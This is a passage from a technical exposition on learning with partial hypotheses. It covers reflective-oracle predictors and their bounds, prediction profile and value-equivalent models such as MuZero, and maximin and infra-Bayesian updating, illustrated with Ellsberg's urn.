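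The oracle also has to handle programs that may run forever. Suppose that, after some history, T outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must choose a number q between 0.6 and 0.9 and answer as if T output 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. This completes T's forecast, so no probability goes to the sequence ending. Dividing 0.6 by the total of 0.7, as M_norm does, would give about 0.86, but the oracle may use any value in the range.

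A program can find q by binary search. It tests whether q is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty tests narrow q down to within one millionth. The program never runs T, so it can't get stuck. If a threshold equals q, the result of that test is random, but q is then an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it.

### A class that contains its own best predictor

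The reflective class consists of the completed distributions of all programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every distribution an ordinary program can compute. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a member, here called ξ, that dominates all the others. They needed it for players who are uncertain about one another's strategies, and Kusum uses it for sequences.

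The obvious candidate is the weighted sum Σ w(ν) · ν over the class, with weights 2^(−K(ν)). Its forecasts are quotients, however, and a program that can approximate the weights only from below cannot approximate such a quotient from below. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program Q that divides by its own completed probabilities instead:

1. Q obtains its own code, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene allows any program to do.
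2. By binary search, it finds the probability ξ(x) that its completed forecasts gave to the history x.
3. It outputs the symbol a with probability Σ w(ν) · ν(xa) / ξ(x), which it can approximate from below.
4. The oracle distributes any probability that is left over.

The completed forecast for a is at least the number in step 3. Multiplying both by ξ(x) gives ξ(xa) ≥ Σ w(ν) · ν(xa), which is dominance with the original weights.

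Programs in the class can look up ξ's forecasts to any precision, so they can also change them. Kusum proves that the class contains every distribution that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts. (The binary search may return slightly different approximations on different runs, so the program stores the first and reuses it.) If a K-bit program turns ξ's forecasts into those of a modified hypothesis ν, then

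ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K−C) · ν(x₁…xₙ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the modification. On every sequence, ξ's total log loss therefore exceeds that of ν by at most (K + C) · ln 2.

This is consistent with Ryabko's construction, in which an environment emits whichever bit the forecaster gave the lower probability and so lies outside the forecaster's class. A program can try to do the same by using the oracle to check whether ξ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then emitting 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This program is in ξ's class. At each step where ξ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, ξ loses at least ln 2 nats and the program loses nothing, because it gives its output probability 1. By dominance, the expected number of such steps is at most the length of the program's description in bits. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. Ryabko's environment breaks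 ties by a fixed rule, which a program with this oracle cannot do reliably because it can't detect an exact tie.

Kusum also asks whether, conversely, ξ's forecasts contain enough information to compute every member of the class. Dominance alone does not guarantee this, because two distributions can give every string similar probabilities while one encodes an uncomputable sequence in small differences. Kusum constructs a variant of ξ that does have the property. For each forecast p that a hypothesis makes, the variant forecasts 1/3 + p/3 after a corresponding history of 1s followed by a single 0. Every sequence passes through at most one such history, so the variant gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it. It is not known whether ξ itself has the property.

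### Following the rule and copying the rest

For the copy rule, the comparison hypothesis ν uses ξ's forecasts for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit matching the first. Their log loss on the first bits is therefore always the same, and ν has no loss on the second bits as long as the sequence obeys the rule. So ξ's total log loss on the copied bits, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most (K + C) · ln 2.

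If K + C is 50, the bound is 34.7 nats. Since 1 − p never exceeds −ln p, the probabilities that ξ gives to wrong copies also add up to at most 34.7. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that this sum can grow without limit for the normalised M. This disproves, for the normalised M, the bound that Lattimore and colleagues had suggested, which was proportional to the rule's complexity. For the reflective predictor, that bound follows from applying dominance once.

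### Rules that give an interval

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that give, for each history, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1. The partial hypothesis is the set of all distributions that satisfy the bounds after every history to which they assign positive probability.

The comparison hypothesis moves ξ's forecast to the nearest point of [l, u]. If the interval is [0.6, 1], a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.6, while a forecast of 0.7 is already inside and stays the same. Let d be the distance that the forecast has to move at a given step, and let K be the length of a program that computes both bounds. If the true distribution is any member of the set, then

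E[Σ d²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where the sum runs over all steps of the infinite sequence.

In the proof, p is the probability ξ gives to a 1 at some step, v is the point of the interval nearest p, and m is the true probability of a 1, which may be anywhere in the interval. D(m ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the single-bit forecasts m and p.

1. By dominance, the sum of ln(ν(xₜ)/ξ(xₜ)), where each term compares the two forecasts for the bit that appeared, is at most (K + C) · ln 2 on every sequence. Its expected value therefore has the same limit.
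2. The expected value of one term, given the history, is D(m ‖ p) − D(m ‖ v). This is how much more ξ should expect to lose than the comparison hypothesis.
3. That difference is at least D(v ‖ p). Subtracting D(v ‖ p) from it leaves (m − v) · ln[ v(1 − p) / (p(1 − v)) ]. If p is below the interval, then v = l, which is above p and no higher than m, so neither factor is negative. If p is above the interval, neither factor is positive. If p is inside, v = p and the logarithm is zero. When v is 0 or 1 and p is outside the interval, m has to equal v, and the difference is exactly D(v ‖ p).
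4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, states that D(v ‖ p) is at least 2(v − p)², which is 2d².

Adding up over all steps gives 2 · E[Σ d²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

The third step removes the need to know m, which may be uncomputable and may change at every step. If the interval is [0.6, 1] and the forecast is 0.4, then v = 0.6, and the advantage of the comparison hypothesis depends on m as follows.

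| True probability m | D(m ‖ 0.4) | D(m ‖ 0.6) | Expected advantage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.335 | 0.092 | 0.243 |
| 1.0 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 0.405 |

The advantage is smallest when the truth is at the edge of the interval. It equals D(0.6 ‖ 0.4) there, or 0.081, just above the 0.080 that Pinsker's inequality guarantees.

The theorem also limits how often the forecast can be far outside the interval. Every step with d above a tolerance ε adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such violations is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²). Nobody has calculated C, which depends on the predictor and the coding conventions, but if K + C were 50, the bound would be about 1,733 for ε = 0.1 and about 173,000 for ε = 0.01. The violations can come at any time, so a learner can't use the bound to determine when the last one has passed.

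Here the expected number of large errors is finite, even if the environment's bits depend on ξ's forecasts, as long as the environment stays within the bounds. Kosoy's more general convergence theorem does not give a count of large errors, and Farina and Perdomo's rates for averages allow them to recur forever.

The first step of the proof holds even if the rule is false. On any data, ξ's total loss exceeds that of its corrected version by at most (K + C) · ln 2. For example, if K + C is 50, a slightly false rule could improve ξ's forecasts by a thousandth of a nat per bit for at most about 35,000 bits.

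### Certain rules, noisy rules and longer events

The selected-bits theorem for certain predictions follows from taking the "true distribution" to be one that gives all its probability to a single sequence. If that sequence obeys the copy rule, whatever its free bits are, the distribution belongs to the rule's set, so ξ's probability for the correct copy tends to 1 on that sequence.

For the noisy copy rule, the interval for the probability that the second bit is 1 is the single point 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. With probability 1, ξ's probability that the copy is correct tends to 0.9. It is not yet known whether the same holds for the normalised M. As in the 2011 theorem, the rule must produce an output on every history, even if that output is an abstention.

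An appendix extends the theorem to events that involve the next m bits, for any fixed m. One such hypothesis is that, at every step, there is a probability of at least 0.9 that the next 20 bits include a 1. It doesn't give an interval for any single bit in advance. If d is now the distance between ξ's probability for the event and the interval, then

E[Σ d²] ≤ m · (K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where K also includes the description of the event and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

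Forecasts made at successive steps cover overlapping stretches of bits, so Kusum divides them into m series without overlaps. With m = 20, the first series contains the forecasts made at steps 1, 21, 41 and so on, and the second those made at steps 2, 22, 42 and so on. Each series has its own comparison hypothesis, which multiplies ξ's probabilities for all continuations in the event by one factor and those for all other continuations by another, so that the event's total probability moves to the nearest point of the interval. The earlier proof then works for each series, with log₂ m extra bits to specify the series. If K + C is again 50, the limit on the expected number of violations above 0.1 is about 38,100, compared with 1,733 for a single bit.

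Kusum's sequences are binary, but these longer events can still express the noisy sensor. If the sensor's three symbols have the two-bit codes 00, 01 and 10, then "symbol 0 has probability at least 0.1" is a rule about the next two bits. The rule applies at the start of each code and makes no prediction in the middle of one. The other two symbols have similar rules. All three rules are true of the sensor, so ξ's forecasts satisfy them in the limit. Kusum also states that the results extend to any finite alphabet.

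### Calibration on every sequence

Comparison hypotheses can also be used to show that ξ is calibrated, without assuming that any rule is true. Kusum's result holds on every sequence. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to its own forecasts being calibrated, but this doesn't guarantee calibration if the actual sequence is one the forecaster considered impossible.

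Choose a computable weight w(p) between 0 and 1 that depends on the forecast p. It might be positive only between 0.3 and 0.4 and fall smoothly to zero at both ends. The comparison hypothesis multiplies ξ's probability for the next bit x by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p),

where y is a fixed fraction between −1/2 and 1/2. The new probabilities still add up to 1. A bettor's capital grows by the same factor if, for each unit of it, the bettor buys y · w(p) tickets on 1 at the price p, where a negative number means selling.

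By dominance, the logarithms of these factors add up to at most some constant A. Let S be the sum of w(p) · (x − p) so far and W the sum of the weights. Since ln(1 + z) is at least z − z² when z is between −1/2 and 1/2, y · S is at most A + y² · W. For positive y, dividing by y · W gives

S/W ≤ A/(y · W) + y.

With A = 34.7, y = 0.01 and a total weight W of one million, the average error is at most 0.0135. As W grows, the first term goes to zero, and we can make y as small as we like. Using −y gives the same bound on errors in the other direction. So if ξ makes forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4 often enough for the total weight to grow without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s on those occasions gets arbitrarily close to that interval.

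### Computing the forecasts

No computer can run ξ. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found in 2016 that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. A program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers so that they converge, but it can't compute how close they are. With that oracle, ξ's forecasts are also computable in the limit, like those of M_norm. Different reflective oracles may complete the same unfinished program differently, so ξ depends on which oracle is used. Kusum's theorems hold for every reflective oracle.

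The construction needs the oracle because the class is universal. For a finite list of interval rules about bits, an ordinary computer can run it. The learner gives each rule a weight and looks for a forecast q that equals the weighted average of the points nearest to q, one from each rule's interval. Such a q always exists, because the average changes continuously with q and stays between 0 and 1. A binary search finds it, because the average never rises faster than q. After each bit, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, treating each rule's nearest point as its forecast.

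The learner is then a Bayesian mixture of the completed rules, and Kusum's proof applies with ln(1/w) in place of (K + C) · ln 2. With a thousand rules of equal weight, the expected number of times the learner violates any true rule by more than 0.1 is at most ln(1000)/0.02, or about 345. In the earlier example, one bettor relied on a probability of at least 0.6 and the other on at most 0.5. If their weights are in the ratio a to b, the learner's forecast is (0.6a + 0.5b)/(a + b), which is also the price at which their bets balanced.

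## Models that predict only what a plan needs

An agent, unlike a forecaster, chooses actions that affect what happens next, and some outcomes are better for it than others. Its model can therefore leave out anything that makes no difference to those choices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act from rewards, have worked on such partial models since the 1990s.

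The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s and the agent chooses an action a. The agent then receives a reward, r(s, a) on average, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. A model consists of estimates of r and p. An agent with a model can plan, which means it can compare policies by calculation instead of trying them out. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable, and the agent has to infer what it needs from its history.

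### Following the ace without predicting the dealer

In the street game Three Card Monte, a dealer shows which of three cards is the ace, turns the cards face down, swaps two of them at each step, and eventually asks the player to find the ace. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2011) uses this game to show how much a complete model can predict that the player doesn't need. A complete model, which the paper calls generative, gives a probability to every possible future, so it has to predict the dealer's swaps. The player only needs to predict, for each of the three cards, whether it would be the ace if flipped now. A model with three states, one for each position of the ace, makes these predictions perfectly. It takes each swap as an input and updates the position, but it gives the swaps no probabilities, just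 as the copy rule gives none to the free bits.

Talvitie and Singh call this a prediction profile model. Their algorithm learns one from data in three steps:

1. For each history in the data, it counts how often each prediction of interest came true afterwards.
2. It groups histories whose counts do not differ significantly. Each group has its own profile, a list of probabilities for the predictions of interest.
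3. It trains a standard model to predict which profile comes next, with the agent's actions and observations as inputs.

In their experiment, the dealer has a 0.5 probability of swapping the pair of cards it has swapped least often, a 0.4 probability of swapping one of the other pairs at random, and a 0.1 probability of asking for a guess. Predicting the swaps would require a running count of all earlier swaps, which no finite number of hidden states can hold. The agent earns 1 for finding the ace when asked and loses 1 for a wrong guess, for not guessing, or for flipping a card too early. The training data are sequences of ten random actions. Talvitie and Singh then gave the learned predictions to a trial-and-error algorithm, which adjusted its policy over a million steps. They averaged the results over 20 trials.

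With enough training data, the prediction error fell to zero, and the agent earned as much as one that received the true predictions. An agent that relied on predictions from a generative model with 30 hidden states, trained on the same data, lost the game more often than it won.

The method requires someone to choose the predictions of interest, and it works only if these take finitely many values. For some choices, the prediction profile model is far more complex than a generative one. Talvitie and Singh do not expect the algorithm to work in more natural settings without changes, because it needs the same histories to occur many times.

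The earlier paper *Simple Local Models for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Talvitie and Singh, 2008) restricts when a model predicts as well as what it predicts. Each local model makes predictions only after certain histories, much like a sleeping specialist. But the learner averages specialists' forecasts because they predict the same symbol, whereas it multiplies local models' probabilities because they predict different features. The product is correct only if the features are independent given the history.

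Talvitie and Singh's largest example is an arcade game in which a ball breaks bricks on a screen of 64 × 42 pixels, with about 10²⁰ possible images. About 25,000 local models each predict one brick, one pixel of background, or the area around one position of the ball. Models of the same type share their parameters, so there are only 12 to train, and none has more than 200 states. Together the models learned to predict the whole screen well in about 100 games, although Talvitie and Singh had specified by hand how to divide the screen.

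### A model has to predict its own inputs

The three-state model of Three Card Monte gives the ace's current position but not its position ten steps from now, which depends on swaps the model doesn't predict. In *Maintaining Predictions Over Time Without a Model*, Talvitie and Singh acknowledge that their approach gives up projecting predictions into the future. An agent can't plan by using such a model to simulate the results of its actions, so their experiments use the predictions as inputs to a trial-and-error method.

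To predict two steps ahead, a model has to use its own prediction of the next step as an input. It therefore has to predict all its inputs and everything those inputs depend on, which is the closure problem. A model used for several steps can safely leave out only what affects neither the reward nor its inputs, directly or indirectly.

Talvitie and Singh illustrate this with a ball that moves along a strip of k pixels and turns back at the ends. To predict whether the ball will be in a particular pixel at the next step, a model needs to observe only that pixel and its two neighbours. If it takes those pixels as inputs, it needs only three states. A generative model of the three pixels also has to predict when the ball will return to them, so it has to track the ball to the end of the strip and back. That takes 2k − 2 states, or 18 for ten pixels, as many as a model of the whole strip.

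Unnecessary inputs can also make a model more complex. *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models* (Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh, 2008) considers an agent on a 3 × 3 grid that wants to predict only whether it will be in the right-hand column. A step east leads there from the middle column but not from the left one, so the model must distinguish all three columns. It can ignore the rows, because the current column and the action determine the next column. By the paper's measure of complexity, which is a lower limit on the number of hidden states, this model scores 3 and a complete one scores 9. But if the model also distinguishes the top left square from the rest of its column, its score rises to 9, because it must then track rows too.

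Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor with 10 positions and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the last one. There are also 20 lights, each on or off. A complete model has 10 · 2²⁰ states, or about 10.5 million. If the lights affect neither movement nor reward, a model with 10 states, one for each position, is enough for plans of any length. This is true however the lights behave, even if they follow an uncomputable pattern or respond to the agent's actions.

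Now suppose that one of the 20 features is whether the floor is wet, instead of a light, and that a step on a wet floor fails half the time. The model's size then depends on what determines whether the floor is wet.

| What determines whether the floor is wet | States needed | Expected steps from the first position to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, if wetness has no effect on movement | 10 | 9 |
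| A new coin toss after each choice of action | 10 | 12 |
| One coin toss at the start | 20 | 9 if dry, 18 if wet |
| The other 19 features | up to 10 · 2²⁰ | depends on those features |

If a new toss decides the floor each time, the model can leave the floor out and use the average chance of success, 0.75. If the floor stays as it was at the start, the model has to include it, which doubles the number of states. If the floor also depends on one of the lights, the model has to include that light too, which doubles the number again, and so on for everything that affects the light.

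An agent doesn't always need exact closure. Talvitie and colleagues give an example with two starting states, a and b. The probability of moving to state c next is 0.2 from a and 0.6 from b, but the probability of reaching state f after two steps is 0.3 from both. A model that doesn't distinguish a from b is wrong about c but right about f, because its errors cancel.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any errors that cancel in the planner's calculations. Many planning methods start with a guess v(s) at the value of each state and improve it with the Bellman update. For a policy π, the update replaces v(s) by

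T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ],

where A is the action that the policy chooses in s, and S′ is the next state. Repeating the update makes the guesses converge to the policy's true values. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy π and every function v in those sets.

For example, suppose an action earns no reward and leads to state B or state D with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The current guesses are 0 for B, 5 for C and 10 for D. The correct update is 0.9 · (0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10) = 4.5. A model in which the action always leads to C also gives 0.9 · 5 = 4.5. This model is value equivalent to the world for these guesses, even though it never predicts the next state correctly and its log loss is infinite.

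The agreement holds only for the chosen functions. If the planner later lowers its guess for C to 2, the correct update is still 4.5, but the model gives 1.8. The agreement also holds only for the chosen policies. Suppose moving left earns 1 and moving right loses 1, and a model has these rewards reversed but is otherwise correct. A policy that picks between the two moves by tossing a fair coin has an average reward of zero in both the world and the model, so the model is value equivalent to the world for that policy. But an agent that used the model to find a better policy might well start moving right.

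Adding policies or functions therefore rules out more models, and with enough of them only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens when the rewards are known. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

degrees of freedom in the transition probabilities. For 10 positions and two actions, two policies are enough to cover every possible policy, for instance one that always moves left and one that always moves right. The limit is then 200 − 20k, so ten independent functions determine the model completely.

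If the true state also includes the 20 lights, the same ten functions constrain very little of what a model predicts. Let each function be 1 at one position and 0 at the others. Their weighted sums are all the functions that depend only on position. A model that predicts movement and reward correctly is value equivalent for all of these functions, whatever it predicts about the lights. If the policies also depend only on position, the update turns any function of position into another function of position. Grimm and colleagues show that a planner whose updates always stay within the chosen set of functions reaches the same solution as it would with the true model.

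But if a wet floor slows the agent, updating a function of position gives a function of both position and whether the floor is wet, which is outside the set. This is the closure problem again. Value equivalence lets a model leave out details only if the chosen functions include everything the planner will compute from them.

Agents usually learn a model by maximum likelihood, which minimises log loss on the next state. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when the learner's class contains one. Log loss counts errors about every detail of the next state, so a limited model may give up accuracy on the details that planning needs. Similarly, the copy rule lost its weight in a Bayesian mixture because its losses on the free bits counted against it.

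They also compared the two ways of learning in small simulated tasks, such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, using data from random actions and models of limited capacity. Agents with models trained for value equivalence generally did better, especially when the capacity was small, even though the limited class was not guaranteed to contain an exactly value-equivalent model.

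### MuZero

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in 2020, learns to plan in games without being given the rules. *OptionZero* (2025) describes MuZero's three neural networks. One turns observations into a hidden state, another predicts the next hidden state and the reward from the current hidden state and an action, and the third gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. MuZero chooses its moves by using these networks to search through possible sequences of actions.

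Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the transition from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own. The model can therefore leave out any part of the screen that doesn't help predict these three quantities. Each predicted hidden state is the input for the next step, which allows a search of any depth, but the predictions may still be wrong.

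Grimm and colleagues conjecture that MuZero in effect learns a value-equivalent model, where the policies are sequences of actions sampled from its own play and the functions are components of its value and policy outputs. They suggest that the variety of these policies and functions may explain why MuZero outperformed earlier systems of the same kind, but acknowledge that their account ignores many details. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), refines the definition. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it restricts the functions to those that the Bellman update leaves unchanged, such as a policy's true values, and this version fits MuZero's training most directly. Even under this account, a model accurate for the sequences MuZero usually plays may be wrong about very different ones.

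More recent work uses the same idea. *OptionZero* extends MuZero's search to learned options, which are courses of action that can last several steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as learning a value-equivalent model and searching inside it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls such models deliberately misspecified, because they may be wrong about the observations as long as they are right about values. It also reports a 2020 result on value-targeted regression, which fits a model to value estimates instead of next states. Under standard assumptions, this method learns about as fast as established methods with proven guarantees.

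### When the missing part has no fixed distribution

Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent knows the current state and that the transition probabilities are fixed. If someone else decides when to wet the corridor floor, following no fixed distribution and perhaps reacting to what the agent does, a step no longer has a single probability of success. There is then no correct Bellman update for a model to match, even though the floor still affects the agent's reward, because every failed step lowers the agent's total reward by 1. Adding the floor's condition to the state doesn't help, because the model would then need the probability that the floor will be wet at the next step.

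A model in the style of Three Card Monte could take the floor as an input and give the chance that the current step succeeds, but it would not give the length of the whole trip. If nine steps in ten have succeeded so far, a ten-state model fitted to that record predicts a trip of 10 steps, but that success rate may not continue.

The agent still knows that each step succeeds with probability at least 0.5, whatever happens to the floor. This partial hypothesis implies that the expected length of the trip along the corridor is between 9 and 18 steps. Suppose there is also a staircase that always takes 15 steps. An agent that plans with the fitted model takes the corridor, while one that plans for the worst case, as in a robust Markov decision process, takes the stairs. Value equivalence cannot determine which route to take, because it requires a single true update and the hypothesis allows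 a range of updates.

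## Choosing actions when a hypothesis is silent

The agent that took the stairs was using the maximin rule. A policy's guarantee is the lower expectation of its total reward, and the rule picks the policy with the highest guarantee. That highest guarantee is the hypothesis's maximin value. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule, with some credal set. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed the general theory of lower expectations. His own rule for choosing actions is weaker, because it ranks one action above another only if the first has higher expected reward under every distribution in the credal set. It therefore doesn't rank the stairs against the corridor.

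*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two levers that pay either 1 or 0. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process sets both probabilities anew at every step. A maximin agent pulls the second lever because its lowest possible expected payoff is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the pairs of probabilities, and its choice depends on that prior. A uniform prior also favours the second lever, but a prior concentrated on the pair (0.7, 0.4) favours the first. Pulling the second lever gives up at most 0.3 in expected payoff per step relative to the better lever, compared with at most 0.5 for the first.

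If both intervals were [0, 1], both guarantees would be 0 and the rule would favour neither lever. All actions tie in this way under any hypothesis that is silent about everything that affects reward, because for every action some member of the set assigns the lowest possible reward. The rule also makes an agent prefer a lever that is certain to give 0.01 to one it knows nothing about, even if the unknown lever would have given 1 every time.

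When two actions have the same guaranteed payoff, an agent can sometimes do better by choosing between them at random. A hypothesis that is silent about the next bit guarantees nothing for a ticket on 1 or a ticket on 0, but an agent that picks one by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff of 1/2, provided that the bit doesn't depend on the toss. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* doesn't assume that such a coin is available, and its policies are deterministic. The agent may use a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment, which might bias its output or respond to it.

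### Ellsberg's urn

Maximin is straightforward to apply to a single choice, but difficulties arise when the agent learns something and has to choose again. This happens with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set therefore contains a distribution for every q between 0 and 2/3, with probability 1/3 for red, q for black and 2/3 − q for yellow.

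Someone draws a ball, and the agent chooses one of two tickets. The first pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 under every member. The second pays 1 if it is red or yellow, which has probability 1 − q, a value that may be as low as 1/3. A maximin agent takes the first ticket.

The agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and may swap tickets. After conditioning on this news, each member gives black a probability of q/(1/3 + q). This ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the members, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The first ticket now pays only for black, so its guarantee is 0. The second pays only for red, so its guarantee is 1/3. The agent therefore swaps, and would pay a small fee to do so.

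But both tickets pay 1 if the ball is yellow, so the choice between them matters only if it is not. An agent that swaps whenever it hears "not yellow" has in effect chosen the second ticket from the start. It is guaranteed 1/3 instead of 2/3, and it also pays the fee. The agent's best plan includes an action it will not want to take when the time comes, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

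The reversal comes from members with few black balls. If q = 0, a ball that isn't yellow must be red, and the first ticket is worthless. But under that member the ball had a 2/3 probability of being yellow, in which case the ticket would have paid, and conditioning discards this part of the ticket's value.

To repair the choice, the agent keeps two things for each member of the set:

- The probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to one. These are 1/3 for red and q for black.
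- The expected payoff from the outcome that did not happen. Both tickets owed 1 for yellow, so this is 2/3 − q.

The first ticket is then worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 under every member. The second is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

| Ticket | Guarantee before the news | After conditioning every member | With the payoff for yellow carried along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
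| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An agent could also avoid the problem by never updating. Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent with plain credal sets can still decide its whole policy in advance and follow it. But then it has to plan for every possible history before its first action.

### Scaled measures with an added constant

Infra-Bayesianism turns this repair into a general update rule. Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which is a pair (λμ, c). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and c is a constant, neither of them negative. If f gives the payoff on each history, the a-measure values it at

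λ · E_μ[f] + c.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every c is 0.

Let L be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the payoff that the agent's policy would have earned on the histories that L rules out. The update has two steps:

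1. Replace each pair (λμ, c) by (λμL, c + λ · μ((1 − L)g)). The first part is the measure restricted to L. The second adds the expected payoff from the histories outside L to the constant.
2. Subtract one number from all the constants, then divide all measures and constants by another, so that a sure payoff of 0 has the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has the value 1.

In the urn example, the second step changes nothing, because payoffs of 0 and 1 already keep their values. A sure payoff of 0 after the news is worth 2/3 − q, which is 0 in the worst case, when q = 2/3. A sure payoff of 1 after the news is worth (1/3 + q) + (2/3 − q) = 1 for every q.

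The rule never reverses a plan. If the agent gets f on the observed histories, the first step assigns f the value λ · μ(Lf) + λ · μ((1 − L)g) + c. The old a-measure assigned the same value to the whole plan of getting f if L happens and g otherwise, so the minimum over the set is also the same. The second step shifts and rescales all values alike, so it doesn't change their order.

The constants matter even when every member gave the observation the same probability. Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The hypothesis allows two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

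The agent plans to say "tails" after tails, which earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and doesn't reduce the reward in the second. If the coin lands heads, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so conditioning gives a tie. With the constants, 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, saying "heads" is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss.

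The scale factors show how well each member predicted the observation. Suppose member A gave it a probability of 0.5 and member B only 0.01, and the agent expected to earn 0.5 on all other histories. The constants are then 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. One action earns 0.4 under A and nothing under B, and another earns nothing under A and 1 under B. The first action is therefore worth 0.45 under A and 0.495 under B, and the second is worth 0.25 and 0.505. The agent takes the first action because it guarantees 0.45 rather than 0.25. B gave the observation so little probability that the choice changes the value under B by only 0.01. Conditioning both members would have discarded the difference in how well they predicted the observation and given each action a guarantee of 0.

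If the set has only one member, subtracting the constant and dividing by the probability of L gives Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this in simulation on four pairs of levers, and their agent with a single a-measure made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian one. Their program stores only the corners of each set. The first step of the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners.

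Under this rule, a choice can depend on what an outcome would have paid even after the news has ruled that outcome out. If neither ticket in the urn example pays anything for yellow, the ticket on red has a guarantee of 1/3 and the ticket on black has a guarantee of 0, both before and after the news. An agent offered these tickets will therefore choose differently from an agent offered the original ones, even though both have the same beliefs and the same news, and face the same choice between a bet on red and a bet on black. Anyone who thinks that only outcomes that are still possible should count will find this hard to accept. An agent with a precise prior can ignore the lost outcomes and still follow its own best plan, but an agent with a credal set and the maximin rule must either let those outcomes count or sometimes abandon its plan.

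The agent also has to know what it would have earned on histories it will never see. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (Adam Shimi, 2021) notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of computing this.

Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy acknowledges this and regards combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning as the main novelty. She also doubts that the update rule is essential, since good learning algorithms may matter more in practice.

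### Hypotheses about an environment that responds

What an agent observes depends on what it does, so Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* represents a partial hypothesis as a function of the agent's policy rather than as a single set of distributions. For each policy, the function returns a credal set (a set of probability distributions) over infinite histories. Gelb calls this function a crisp causal law. For example, a law might imply that pulling the first lever pays with probability at least 0.3 and leave the second lever's probability unconstrained. Kosoy and Appel now recommend her introduction instead of their original sequence, whose notation is obsolete. Gelb's work uses only credal sets until its fifth and last part.

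The agent has several such laws and gives each a prior weight. For each law, it calculates the value a policy guarantees under the worst member of that law's set. It then values the policy at the weighted average of these guarantees. The agent therefore uses ordinary probability for its uncertainty about which law is true and assumes the worst about whatever each law leaves open.

Kosoy argues that an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its hypotheses even if the true environment is too complex for any of them, because they probably include a coarser description of it that is still useful. The agent could start with an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses, replace each hypothesis it can't compute with a coarser one it can, and keep the original weights.

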